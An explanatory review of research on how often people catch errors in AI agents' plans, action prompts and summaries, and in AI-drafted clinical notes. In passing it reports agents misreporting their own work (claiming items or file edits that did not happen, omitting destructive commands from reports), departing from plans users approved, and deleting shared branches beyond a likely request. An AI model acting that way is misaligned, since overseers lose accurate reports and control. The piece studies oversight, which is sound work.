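# How well people catch errors in AI-generated plans and summaries

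## What does a reviewer approve, and what counts as catching an error?

An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for someone, such as searching the web, editing files, filling in forms or sending messages. Agents make mistakes, so most products ask a person to read and approve a text the agent has written, usually a list of the steps it plans to take or an account of what it has done. This review helps only if the person notices when the text is wrong, and researchers can measure how often people notice.

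Suppose a clerk at Long Beach City Council has to summarise a council meeting for the mayor, who needs the key decisions, discussions and action items. The clerk gives the transcript to an AI assistant, which proposes six steps: summarise the agenda items, explain the background, note who took part, summarise what the councilmembers said, record the decision and the vote, and mention how the meeting closed, including the note of thanks. The list looks sensible and the clerk presses "Approve", even though none of the steps collects the action items.

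Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) created this plan by instructing GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to leave out an essential step. The 214 people in their experiment rated how ready the plan was for use and wrote feedback on it instead of pressing a button. A mistake that a tester inserts on purpose, in a place the reviewer does not know, is called a seeded error. This one is difficult to spot because almost nothing on the list looks wrong. To find it, a reader has to go back to the request and check what the list is missing.

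### Plan, action, result

The clerk approved a plan. People also approve single actions during the work, and summaries or results afterwards. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype that operates a web browser for its user, has its user review all three. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe an employee who wants a shuttle to work the next day. Before the agent starts, the employee corrects the booking link and the pick-up spot in a list of proposed steps and presses "Accept Plan". During the work, the agent stops and asks the employee to approve the booking. Afterwards, the employee checks the agent's final answer to see that it booked the right shuttle. A review screen is the interface on which a person does any of this.

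The plan screen shows the employee the intended approach in ordinary sentences. Mozannar and colleagues considered writing the plan as a computer program, which would allow far more flexible plans, but chose sentences because users understand them more easily. A reader can easily understand a plan, as with the clerk's, without being able to tell whether it is right. The plan screen also cannot show what has not happened yet, such as what the agent will do when the shuttle turns out to be full.

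An action prompt is much more exact. It shows the specific command, payment or file, but not the purpose. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post about its coding agent, Anthropic describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a parallel version of a codebase). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Someone reading that command can see exactly what will happen, but still has to remember what they asked for and decide whether the command matches it.

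A summary gives the outcome in a few lines and hides the work. Magentic-UI collapses each step once it is complete, so a user who wants to check the answer must expand the trace (the step-by-step record of what the agent did) or ask the agent a follow-up question. An agent's summary of its own work can also be false. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use Magentic-UI to put a pizza in an online shopping cart. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The participant read the log, which listed three items added, and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

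### Why approval moved to the plan

Agents still commonly ask users for approval before each action. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 commercial and open-source agent systems as of April 2026 and found approval during the run in 15 of them. The number of prompts is a problem. They note that a single request to reorganise an application's login code can set off dozens, one for each file the agent writes and each command it runs.

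In *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), Anthropic says it added Plan Mode to Claude Code because users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. Plan Mode shows the whole plan up front and lets the user edit and approve it before anything happens. The company says users most want to exercise judgment on the overall strategy.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Neither figure measures how well users review. Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve most of them, and a user may reject a sound plan after changing their mind about what they want. A test in the same post gives better evidence. A vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%)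 blocked it. That rate may be lower than careful owners of real code would manage, because the testers worked in a test environment where none of their own code was at stake, and Anthropic published the figure to justify a product change. Even so, careful owners would have to do far better than 13.6% to justify prompting on every action.

From August 2026, the product changed to use an automated check for those single approvals by default on most individual and team subscriptions. Its users now mainly review plans and results.

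Other developers adopted plan approval for different reasons. *Osprey*, a framework for running agents on particle accelerator controls, generates a complete plan before the agent uses any tools. *Osprey* (2025) argues that an agent that decides one step at a time gives operators few natural points to intervene before a costly or irreversible action. In Notion's *Plan Mode* (2026), part of a product for documents and databases, the agent asks clarifying questions before writing its plan because the user's intent may be unclear.

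Mozannar and colleagues make the fullest case for having users and agents plan together. They hypothesise that it resolves ambiguity early, when corrections take little effort, and lets users add what they know. For example, someone who asks for a laptop charger may know that only the manufacturer's site sells the official one, while the agent plans to look on Amazon. These are good reasons, but they also suggest that a user who has seen the plan can monitor the work less closely. That is riskier because it assumes that the plan predicts what the agent will do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers apparently made this assumption, treating an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions.

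### What can be wrong

Ghosh and colleagues sort the errors in plans into four types. The first is a missing step, as in the council plan. The second is a wrong step. In another of their tasks, the assistant must report to a design team on user reviews of an app, many of them complaints, and step five of its plan is to emphasise the positives. The third is an irrelevant step, as when a plan for a short news brief about new historical findings includes a step to divide the article into themes. The fourth is an illogical order, such as choosing quotations before sorting the reviews they are meant to illustrate. The researchers planted only the first three types in their experiment.

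Summaries have their own kinds of error, which GPT-4o's drafts for the same experiment illustrate. A summary can make an unsupported claim, which its source neither confirms nor contradicts. In the draft for the mayor, the council's motion passes "unanimously", but the transcript records only that it carried. (Ghosh and colleagues list the missing step as the only error seeded in that task, so GPT-4o seems to have added the unanimous vote itself.) A summary can also contradict its source. The app report mentions "minor friction points" in "a small number of reviews", but the file it summarises contains many complaints about lost reminders and unreliable syncing. Finally, a summary can omit something important, as the mayor's summary omits the action items.

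A reviewer can pick out a false claim on the page and look it up, but to find an omission, they have to know the source or the request well enough to expect what is missing.

An agent can also carry out a sound plan badly. Ghosh and colleagues excluded such cases from their experiment by making every draft consistent with its plan, but users often complain about them in practice. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for reports of agents handling a task in a way the user did not expect, and found 6,623. Of these reports, 11.5% describe agents departing from the expected course of the work, including from plans the user had approved, and 1.8% describe bad plans. The researchers paraphrase one complaint as "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." A further 10.3% describe false self-reports, such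 as an agent claiming to have updated fifteen files when it had left one unchanged.

These complaints show that the failure happens, but not how often. People post about what annoys them, and they don't post about a bad plan they never recognised as bad. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users which failures they had met, the ranking was unrelated to the one on Reddit. Reviewing the plan more carefully won't catch this failure, because there is nothing wrong to find when the reviewer approves the plan.

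### Four outcomes, and two ways to score them

The item under review is either faulty or sound, and the reviewer either rejects it or lets it through, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Reviewer rejects or flags it | Reviewer approves it |
|---|---|---|
| **Item is faulty** | Caught error | Missed error |
| **Item is sound** | False alarm | Correct approval |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, counting both caught errors and correct approvals. The catch rate is the share of faulty items that the reviewer caught, so it uses only the top row. A reviewer can score very high on one measure and very low on the other. The three imaginary reviewers below each check 100 plans, 10 of which are faulty.

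| Reviewer | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Correct approvals | Accuracy | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 90% | 0% |
| Reads and often objects | 7 | 3 | 18 | 72 | 79% | 70% |
| Rejects everything | 10 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 10% | 100% |

The person who approves everything has the best accuracy of the three and might as well not be there. The arithmetic behind this is short. If *p* is the share of plans that are faulty, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of sound plans that the reviewer wrongly rejects, then

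accuracy = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*).

When *p* is small, the first term has little effect on the score. If one plan in a hundred is faulty, a reviewer who approves everything scores 99%, and that score rises as the AI produces fewer faulty plans.

The catch rate isn't enough by itself either, because a reviewer can reach 100% by refusing everything, as the bottom row of the table shows. Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code involves the same trade-off. Its fast first stage, which Anthropic tuned to be cautious, missed 6.6% of a small set of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a slower second stage to recheck the flagged actions cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. A proper test therefore needs both sound and faulty items, and it scores how well reviewers tell the two apart (their sensitivity) separately from how readily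 they approve (their criterion).

Researchers also have to decide what counts as catching an error. In the test with the dangerous command, blocking it counted as a catch, whatever the reason. Ghosh and colleagues compared each participant's written feedback with the fault they had planted. Someone who sent the council plan back because the background section seemed too long would have caught the error under the first rule but not the second. The catch rate also depends on whether researchers count summaries or individual errors. If a reviewer finds two of the five errors in a summary and rejects the summary, the catch rate is 100% by summary and 40% by error.

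A reviewer may also notice an error and accept it. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, a participant collecting tuna recipes with the agent's help noticed a mistake in the result and thought it acceptable. Participants' ideas of a correct answer often shifted as they worked. Seeding errors avoids some of this uncertainty because the tester decides in advance what is wrong, though a reviewer can still disagree.

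In this literature, missing an error is called overreliance, which means accepting AI output that is wrong. Ghosh and colleagues use the term this way and call rejecting sound output underreliance. Some papers use overreliance more broadly. The instructions for sorting incident reports in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also cover people who became inattentive because they trusted the automation. That is closer to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself. Automation bias is one of several causes of overreliance. A clerk who compares the plan with the mayor's request line by line and still overlooks the action items has overrelied on the assistant just as much as a clerk who never looked, and a count of missed errors does not distinguish between them.

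## How well do people judge AI-generated plans?

People who read an AI-generated plan for an everyday task seem to trust it about as often when it is faulty as when it is sound. They are much better at judging plans for logic puzzles, where they have the rules and the goal in front of them. The evidence on everyday tasks comes mainly from *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), in which 248 people recruited online worked with an agent on six tasks. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, and acted on simulated banks, airlines and repair services, so participants risked none of their own money.

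### Trust in sound and faulty plans

Each plan was a numbered outline. In the television repair plan, for example, step 3 was to book the service, with sub-steps for the brand, the fault and the appointment time. The agent then turned each main step into one action, such as a call to a tool that buys currency.

He and colleagues gave users two kinds of control. With the first, users could edit the plan before the agent started by rewriting, adding, or deleting steps, or splitting a step in two. With the second, the agent showed each proposed action during the run, and the user approved it by pressing "Proceed", typed feedback, or chose a different action and filled in its details by hand. One group had both controls, one had neither, and the other two each had a different one, with 60 to 64 people in every group.

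After the planning stage, participants said whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome. Everyone in the two groups that could not edit the plans judged the same six. For these groups, distrusting a faulty plan is the closest measure of catching an error, and distrusting a sound plan is a false alarm. The table gives the rate for the group with no control first, then for the group that approved each action.

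| Task | Fault in the plan | Distrusted the plan | Correct outcome with no user control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Two actions in one step | 11%, 20% | 0% |
| Repay a credit card | Missing step | 21%, 11% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Surplus step | 10%, 3% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | None | 6%, 3% | 95% |
| Book return flights | None | 13%, 16% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 19%, 19% | 6% |

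On average across these rates, participants distrusted 13% of both the faulty and the sound plans. Rejecting one plan in eight at random would have worked as well. Across all four groups, the correlation between a plan's quality and people's trust in it was 0.056, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

He and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.72 between plan quality and "calibrated" trust, meaning trust in a good plan or distrust of a bad one. But most participants trusted nearly every plan, and that alone would produce a positive correlation, even if they couldn't tell good plans from bad ones. Someone who trusts every plan is counted as calibrated only when the plan is good.

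Some of the misses are debatable because the researchers asked about the outcome but scored answers against a rating of the plan's text. The credit-card plan lacked a step, but the agent working alone got the right result 78% of the time, so a person who trusted that plan was usually right about what would happen. The opposite happened with the trip to Japan, where the plan was fine but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request.

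The currency plan is the clearest test. The agent took only one action per step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. The plan failed every time in the groups that could not edit it, yet 80% to 89% of people in those groups had trusted it. Even here, the fault depends on how this particular agent carries out plans, and a reader who didn't have the one-action rule in mind would see two sensible instructions under a sensible heading.

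He and colleagues explain in their introduction that plausible plans can mislead users into trusting an LLM agent that is wrong, and the study's trust rates are consistent with this. Their abstract says that users "can easily mistrust the LLM agents with plans that seem plausible", using "mistrust" to mean misplaced trust rather than its usual sense of distrust. The published conference version keeps this wording.

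People did trust wrong plans, but the experiment doesn't show whether plausibility was the reason. All six plans had the same tidy structure, and nobody saw a clumsy version for comparison. He and colleagues call plausibility "a potential cause". Some comments fit that explanation, such as one from a participant who mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine". But participants may have trusted the agent from the start, or may not have thought very hard, since the bonus payments (five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result) did not depend on the answer to the trust question.

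People who had more experience with language models were no better at judging the plans, but they reported more trust in the assistant (correlations of 0.31 to 0.41 on four trust scales).

### What editing and step approval changed

Letting people edit the plans made them slightly worse. Average quality on a five-point scale was 3.8 without editing and 3.6 or 3.7 with it.

Editing helped with one task, the currency exchange. The plan's average rating rose from 2.0 to 2.3 or 2.4, and its success rate rose from zero to 10% in one editing group and 13% in the other. People in these groups still got a wrong result in nearly nine out of ten runs, even though they had a "Split step" button on the screen.

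The three sound plans started with a perfect rating of 5.0, so editing could not improve them, and it lowered their ratings to between 4.3 and 4.8. For the alarms, the success rate was 95% and 89% in the groups that could not edit, compared with 75% and 82% in the groups that could. Editing also worsened the repair plan, which was already faulty.

It is less clear what people did wrong. They deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split them 126 times. Only the repair plan had a step that needed deleting, so 121 deletions, one for each person who could edit, would have been enough. Some of the other deletions were probably part of rewriting a step, but some likely removed details the agent needed.

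Mozannar and colleagues' case for planning together relies on users knowing things the agent doesn't. These results don't refute it, because the participants were editing plans for a stranger's television and credit card and had no such knowledge to add. The agent was also unusually rigid, and one that tolerates loosely worded plans would probably suffer less from bad edits. He and colleagues varied neither the participants' knowledge nor the agent's rigidity, so both points are inferences. The experiment does show that letting users edit plans is not a safeguard by itself, and that it helps overall only if the benefit of repairing faulty plans outweighs the damage to sound ones.

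Approving each action helped most with the trip to Japan, where the plan was right but the agent chose the wrong itinerary. Success rose from 3–6% to 22–23%. More than three-quarters of those runs still failed, although users could have caught the mismatch by rereading the request. Across all six tasks, neither kind of control significantly improved outcomes or made people's trust more accurate. Users with control also found the work more demanding, and the group with no control was the most confident of the four.

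A perfect plan reviewer would have prevented only some of the failures, because about a third of the runs with top-rated plans still produced a wrong result. In roughly half of those failures, the agent filled in a wrong detail, and in most of the rest it failed to produce a valid action.

It can also be hard to tell whether an agent followed its plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), two annotators read 100 records of agents doing simulated household chores, such as heating a tomato, and judged whether each agent had kept to the structure of its declared plan. They agreed on 71% of the records. Chance alone would have produced about 55% agreement, so their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.35. A user who glances at the log can't be expected to judge this reliably when two people looking for departures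 from the plan disagreed so often.

### A puzzle with stated rules

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, used a much stricter kind of plan. In their puzzle, a robot with two grippers has to carry each ball to its assigned room. It can move to a room, pick up a ball or drop one. Thirty people judged two plans from each of four planners and earned a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting incorrect ones.

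One planner was a classical solver, a search program whose plans were always right. The other three used GPT-4o, and half of their plans were right. One of these three included an explanation with its plans, and another let people choose a line in the plan and have the model rewrite it from there.

| Planner | Plans judged correctly, out of 2 | When people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Classical solver | 1.76 | Before learning whether the plan was right |
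| GPT-4o | 1.52 | Before learning whether the plan was right |
| GPT-4o with explanation | 1.76 | After reading the explanation |
| GPT-4o with refinement | 1.38 | After seeing the rewritten plan |

Chen and colleagues do not separate missed errors from false alarms, but some arithmetic helps. The solver was never wrong, so every mistake about it was a false alarm, which makes the false alarm rate 12%. With plain GPT-4o, one of the two plans was right and the other wrong. If *f* is the false alarm rate and *c* the catch rate, the expected score is

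(1 − *f*) + *c* = 1.52, so *c* = 0.52 + *f*.

The catch rate was therefore at least 52%, and about 64% if people rejected GPT-4o's correct plans as often as they rejected the solver's. These are rough figures from a small study, but far above the 13% for everyday plans.

The same arithmetic undermines the comparison with the solver. Chen and colleagues conclude that correct planners make people judge plans more accurately, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). Someone who accepted every plan without reading it would score 2 with the solver and 1 with GPT-4o, so a higher score with the solver doesn't show that people read its plans better.

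The benefit of explanations was statistically significant (p = 0.020), but it is even harder to interpret because the researchers wrote the explanations by hand and included in each one whether the plan was right. For example, one explanation was that the plan was wrong because the robot never moved ball 4 from room 4 to room 1. Even with the answer in front of them, people got 12% of their decisions about whether to accept the plan wrong. An AI system that explains its own faulty plan may well explain why the plan is right, and the experiment did not test that case.

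Refinement seems to have helped least. People judged an average of 1.38 plans correctly, fewer than with plain GPT-4o, but trusted the planner more afterwards (4.45 against 3.85 on a seven-point scale). Neither difference was significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may assume a revised plan has been corrected and read it less critically. This is still a hypothesis, but it is a reasonable concern for any product with a "revise plan" button.

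People may have done so much better here because a missing step can leave a visible mismatch with the goal. In one of the puzzles, ball 2 starts in room 3 and has to end in room 2. The plan has the robot pick it up in room 3, go to room 2, drop it, and continue to room 4 with another ball. If the drop were missing, a reader who followed the plan step by step would reach the end and find ball 2 still in the gripper.

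Let *s*₀ be the starting position and *s*ᵢ the position after step *i*. A plan is valid if the rules allow every step *i* in position *s*ᵢ₋₁ and the final position meets the goal. The reader has the start, the rules and the goal, which is all the information needed to check the plan step by step.

Software can do this kind of checking too. In *GuideFetch* (2026), a framework for assistive robot dogs, an automatic validator accepted two valid plans and rejected all 32 altered versions, each with one planted change. But in simulation, missions using plans that passed the validator succeeded only about 80% of the time. A plan can satisfy every stated rule and still fail for a reason the rules don't cover.

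Requests to an office assistant or a travel agent leave out much more. Nobody writes down every condition a good trip has to meet or every restriction in the booking system. Reviewers have to supply these from memory and common sense before they can check the plan against them. Chen and colleagues did not test vague requests, and the two experiments differ in many other ways, including the bonuses and how people gave their verdicts. Vagueness therefore can't explain the whole gap between 13% and 64%, though it probably explains a good part of it.

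### Missing steps and unstated assumptions

The credit-card plan shows that catching an error may require knowledge that is in neither the request nor the plan. The user gave the last five digits of the card, and the plan went straight to looking up the debt. It left out the step of finding the full card number, which the agent's tools needed. To notice this, a reader had to know how the payment system worked and ask where the full number would come from.

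Readers notice a missing step in a plan, like an omission from a summary, only if they expect that step to be there. A wrong step is easier to spot because readers can compare it with the request. An unstated assumption is even harder to spot than a missing step, because every step may be present and correct as long as the assumption holds.

This argument is an inference, and no experiment described here tests it properly. In He and colleagues' results, each fault appeared in only one plan, and people were least likely to distrust the plan with a surplus step, not the one with a missing step. Only 3% to 10% distrusted it. The surplus step was to notify the user of the reservation number, which looks courteous, but the agent had no tool for notifying anyone. In the run that the researchers print, it sent the repair request a second time. Ghosh and colleagues' experiment can't rank the types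 of error either, because different tasks contained different errors. They note this limitation in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

Whether people catch an error may depend less on its type than on whether they have the information needed to spot it. A missing step is easy to find in the gripper puzzle but hard to find in the credit-card plan. An unnecessary step is easy to spot when it contradicts the request, but hard when readers would need the agent's list of tools to see that it is useless.

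Researchers who need reliable judgments of plans tend to give annotators something to check the plans against. *StepBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents understand procedures, had three annotators look for critical failures in 200 generated plans, including omitted essential steps, and gave them a set of reference steps to compare each plan with. A user who is asked to approve an agent's plan has no such list.

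Few other experiments have involved ordinary users. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) studied 13 volunteers from an industry research lab as they revised plans in two interfaces. Most of them used language models constantly, and the group is too small and too expert to show how often other people would catch errors.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 77 people to plan a trip to Copenhagen with an AI assistant that could introduce 20 planted errors, such as wrong admission prices and places that are not in the city. Participants had 15 minutes and a search engine. If they questioned an error, the assistant defended it.

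The researchers scored each itinerary by how many of the 20 errors remained in it. This score can overstate how many errors people caught, because leaving out a museum also removes its false price. A short itinerary would score well even if the person who wrote it had noticed no errors. All the errors were wrong facts that a search could expose, so the study didn't test whether people notice missing steps.

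In Liu and colleagues' recordings, people who kept more errors often pasted from the assistant five or six times a minute, usually whole paragraphs, and left the text unchanged. Those who kept fewer errors pasted less and edited what they pasted. They also tended to read the task carefully before turning to the assistant. Some described having a rough outline in mind first, and one said they tried to imagine travelling to Copenhagen. This is a correlation, and careful people may simply be more likely both to work this way and to catch errors. But an outline made beforehand gives readers something to compare a plan with, which could help them notice omissions, so it would be worth testing whether making one reduces errors.

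Unstated assumptions also cause trouble for researchers who design these experiments. In He and colleagues' flight task, the user mentions an important meeting next Wednesday, then asks to fly from London to Amsterdam tomorrow morning and return tomorrow night. Unless tomorrow is that Wednesday, the user will miss the meeting or has mixed up the dates. The plan books the flights as requested, and the researchers rated it as fully correct. A good human assistant would have asked about the dates first, but a participant who distrusted the plan for that reason would have counted as wrong.

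## How many errors do people catch in AI-written summaries and drafts?

Most of the people who judged everyday plans were handling a stranger's task and had no special knowledge of it. Medicine gives a better idea of how well experts catch errors, because doctors already review AI-written drafts as part of their job. In an experiment modelled on this work, doctors missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts.

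### Doctors checking replies to patients

Some health systems use a language model to draft doctors' replies to messages that patients send through an online portal. Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check these drafts in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington worked through 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether each physician's edits addressed them.

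On average, the 20 physicians missed 66.6% of the four faulty drafts. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician fixed all four. Still, 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

According to epocrates, a medical reference service, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts exactly as the AI had written them, and 13 to 15 physicians failed to fix the errors adequately. If both ranges show how results varied across the four drafts, seven to nine physicians sent each draft unedited, and another four to eight edited it without adequately fixing the error. A hospital that monitored only whether doctors edited their drafts would wrongly count the second group as careful reviewers.

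The one-third figure comes from an experiment with four errors and 20 people, and easier or harder errors could change it a lot. Doctors in real clinics also leave most drafts unused. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of such tools, and in three live deployments clinicians used only 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. Errors in unused drafts don't reach patients, so fewer errors probably reach patients than the experiment suggests. But clinicians also reject drafts because of their tone, and low use doesn't show that they reject the ones with errors. The errors can be serious. In one study in the review, which used 100 hypothetical messages from cancer patients, about 7% of the AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

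### When review works better

A study at an emergency department in Seoul had a more encouraging result. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases, first by hand and then by editing a language model's drafts. The researchers audited the drafts and found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in.

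That result covers a single error, and a standard 95% confidence interval for five successes out of six is 36% to over 99%. The low end is just above the catch rate in the portal experiment. These physicians also had an unusual advantage because they had already written their own notes on the same 50 cases, with only an hour's break between the two sessions. This left them well placed to notice a splint that was never part of the patient's treatment.

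Editing also slightly lowered the drafts' scores for completeness (from 4.34 to 4.23 out of 5) and correctness (from 4.45 to 4.38), as rated by three other emergency physicians who didn't know which notes had been edited. The edited notes were more concise. The differences are tiny, but they are consistent with He and colleagues' experiment, where users who could edit plans made the sound ones worse. With the drafts, the median time to finish a note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32, which leaves little time to check a note against a patient's record.

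The literature on AI scribes, tools that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, reports a much larger benefit. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which followed 217 notes that doctors dictated in 2016. The percentages are shares of notes with at least one error that could affect a patient's care, and most of the drop came before the doctors saw the text.

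| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition output | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After a professional transcriptionist edited it | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed it | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

Transcriptionists reduced these errors by 91%, and physicians then halved the number that remained. The remaining errors were probably harder to catch, so this doesn't prove that doctors are worse proofreaders. But transcriptionists edit for a living and can check the text against the recording, while physicians have to rely on the patient's chart and their memory, and the typical note wasn't signed for almost a day.

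Speech recognition in 2016 also made mistakes that are easy to see, such as writing "cereal" for "serial" and "driving an Academy" instead of a Camry, while a language model's mistakes usually come in fluent sentences. Doctors still signed some notes with very visible faults. Transcriptionists leave a blank between question marks when they can't make out a word, so that the physician can fill it in. Zhou and colleagues found 16 signed notes with these marks still in them, and in three of those the missing word was clinically significant.

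The good results came from people who could compare the draft with something else, either the audio (the transcriptionists) or their own notes (the Seoul physicians). The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that this made the difference, but it is consistent with the results for plans, where people did far better on a puzzle with a stated goal and rules.

### Why omissions are harder to catch

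In one case collected by Zhou and colleagues, a doctor dictated a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, at 5 mg every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", the transcriptionist didn't restore it, and the doctor signed the note. The signed instruction reads as normal and contains only words the doctor said.

The physician could have caught this omission only by remembering the missing words, much as someone checking a plan can catch a missing step only by expecting it. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* that this reliance on memory may make omissions the hardest errors for clinicians to find, especially if they review their notes after seeing several more patients.

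One study tested two commercial AI scribes in simulated consultations. Researchers played the patients and medical residents played the doctors, reading from scripts of 11 real consultations. The scribes produced 44 draft notes, and the residents found 127 errors in 31 of them. Of these errors, 88 (69%) were omissions, such as not recording which ear was examined. The residents had just acted out the conversations, but even so, the count includes only the omissions they noticed. It measures how often scribes make errors, and a doctor at the end of a long clinic might catch far fewer.

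The same limit applies to studies of scribes in real clinics. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked 31 physicians at a Californian health system to rate drafts from their own visits, typically about four hours later. The physicians reported omissions in 18% of 356 notes and invented information in 11.5%. In 5.3% of the notes, they found an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One of these drafts left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed.

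In the same pilot, physicians submitted 14.9% of 960 notes without changing a word. Many of those notes may have been fine. But the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. Specialty and taste in prose explain some of that variation, but the physicians probably didn't all check equally closely.

Surveys of doctors also can't establish what share of errors they catch, because doctors can't report errors they didn't notice. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 141 British general practitioners who use AI scribes. 44% said they find errors in 10% to 30% of their notes, and 16% said they correct 10% of their notes or fewer.

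*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) found omissions in all six scribes it compared, but omissions aren't always the most common error. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026), a scribe that also used video made 36 wrong entries and 10 omissions in 2,160 data points from simulated medication histories. Medication histories may also be easier to check for gaps. If the form has a box for the dose, an empty box shows the reader that the dose is missing.

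An omission is less likely to matter than an invention. O'Kane and colleagues cite figures showing that 1.47% of note sentences contained invented content and 3.45% of transcript sentences were wrongly left out of the note. Of the inventions, 44% could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions.

Song and colleagues' audit gives a reason for the difference. Besides the invented splint, the researchers found six AI drafts that left something out. They compared these drafts with 36 notes that physicians had written by hand for the same six cases, and 21 of the notes left out the same item as the draft. Song and colleagues take this to mean that the items weren't important. That is plausible, but several tired physicians could also forget the same important item. The researchers didn't check whether physicians had added the missing items to the AI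 drafts, so the study gives a catch rate only for the invented splint.

Few studies directly compare how often reviewers catch each type of error, but Zhou and colleagues' counts allow a rough comparison. Between the transcriptionist's version and the signed note, wrong words fell by 42%, missing words by 24%, and extra words by 18%. Missing words were therefore harder to catch than wrong ones, as the argument from memory predicts, but extra words were at least as hard. Most of the extra words were minor English words such as "the", so they are a poor guide to how often reviewers catch invented details such as a splint. The claim that omissions are harder to catch rests more on the argument from memory than on measured catch rates.

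### What agents leave out of their self-reports

A doctor who reviews a scribe's note was present at the consultation, but people who give a job to an AI agent often do something else while it works and then read its self-report, a summary of what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these reports with what the agents did in 5,851 coding sessions from real developers. No human reviewers took part, so the study covers the errors in the reports, not how many of them people catch.

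The sessions contained 355,942 tool calls, each a single action such as opening a file, editing it or running a command. The software around the agent records these calls automatically, and the agent has no hand in writing the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich split each agent's final message into separate claims and matched each claim to at most one action in the log. They then calculated

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to ÷ all actions in the log).

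The average was 0.906, which means that a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions, or about one in eleven.

Much of the high omission score comes from reports being far shorter than sessions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Each claim can match at most one action, so a four-claim report on a 59-action session has an omission score of at least 1 − 4/59, or 93%, however well the agent writes it. For example, a claim that the agent updated fifteen files would match one edit, and the other fourteen would count as omissions.

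A second measure has the same problem. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the kinds of action the report implied, using six categories such as reading, writing and running commands. They compared the list with the log using the F1 score, which is 1 when the two match exactly and falls when the list includes wrong items or omits real ones. The average was 0.202, and they conclude that a reader could recover about a fifth of the log. But the low scores mainly show that the reports are short. A list of four correct actions out of 59 would score only 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59), or 0.13, and the median session scored 0.143.

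Omitting an action from a report is an error only if mentioning it would have changed what the reader did next. A developer doesn't need a list of the dozens of irrelevant files an agent may open while fixing a bug. About 0.3% of the tool calls (1,148) matched patterns for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents. The omission score gives such a deletion the same weight as opening a file. A report that mentioned 58 of 59 actions and left out the deletion would score almost perfectly, far higher than a more useful report that mentioned only the deletion.

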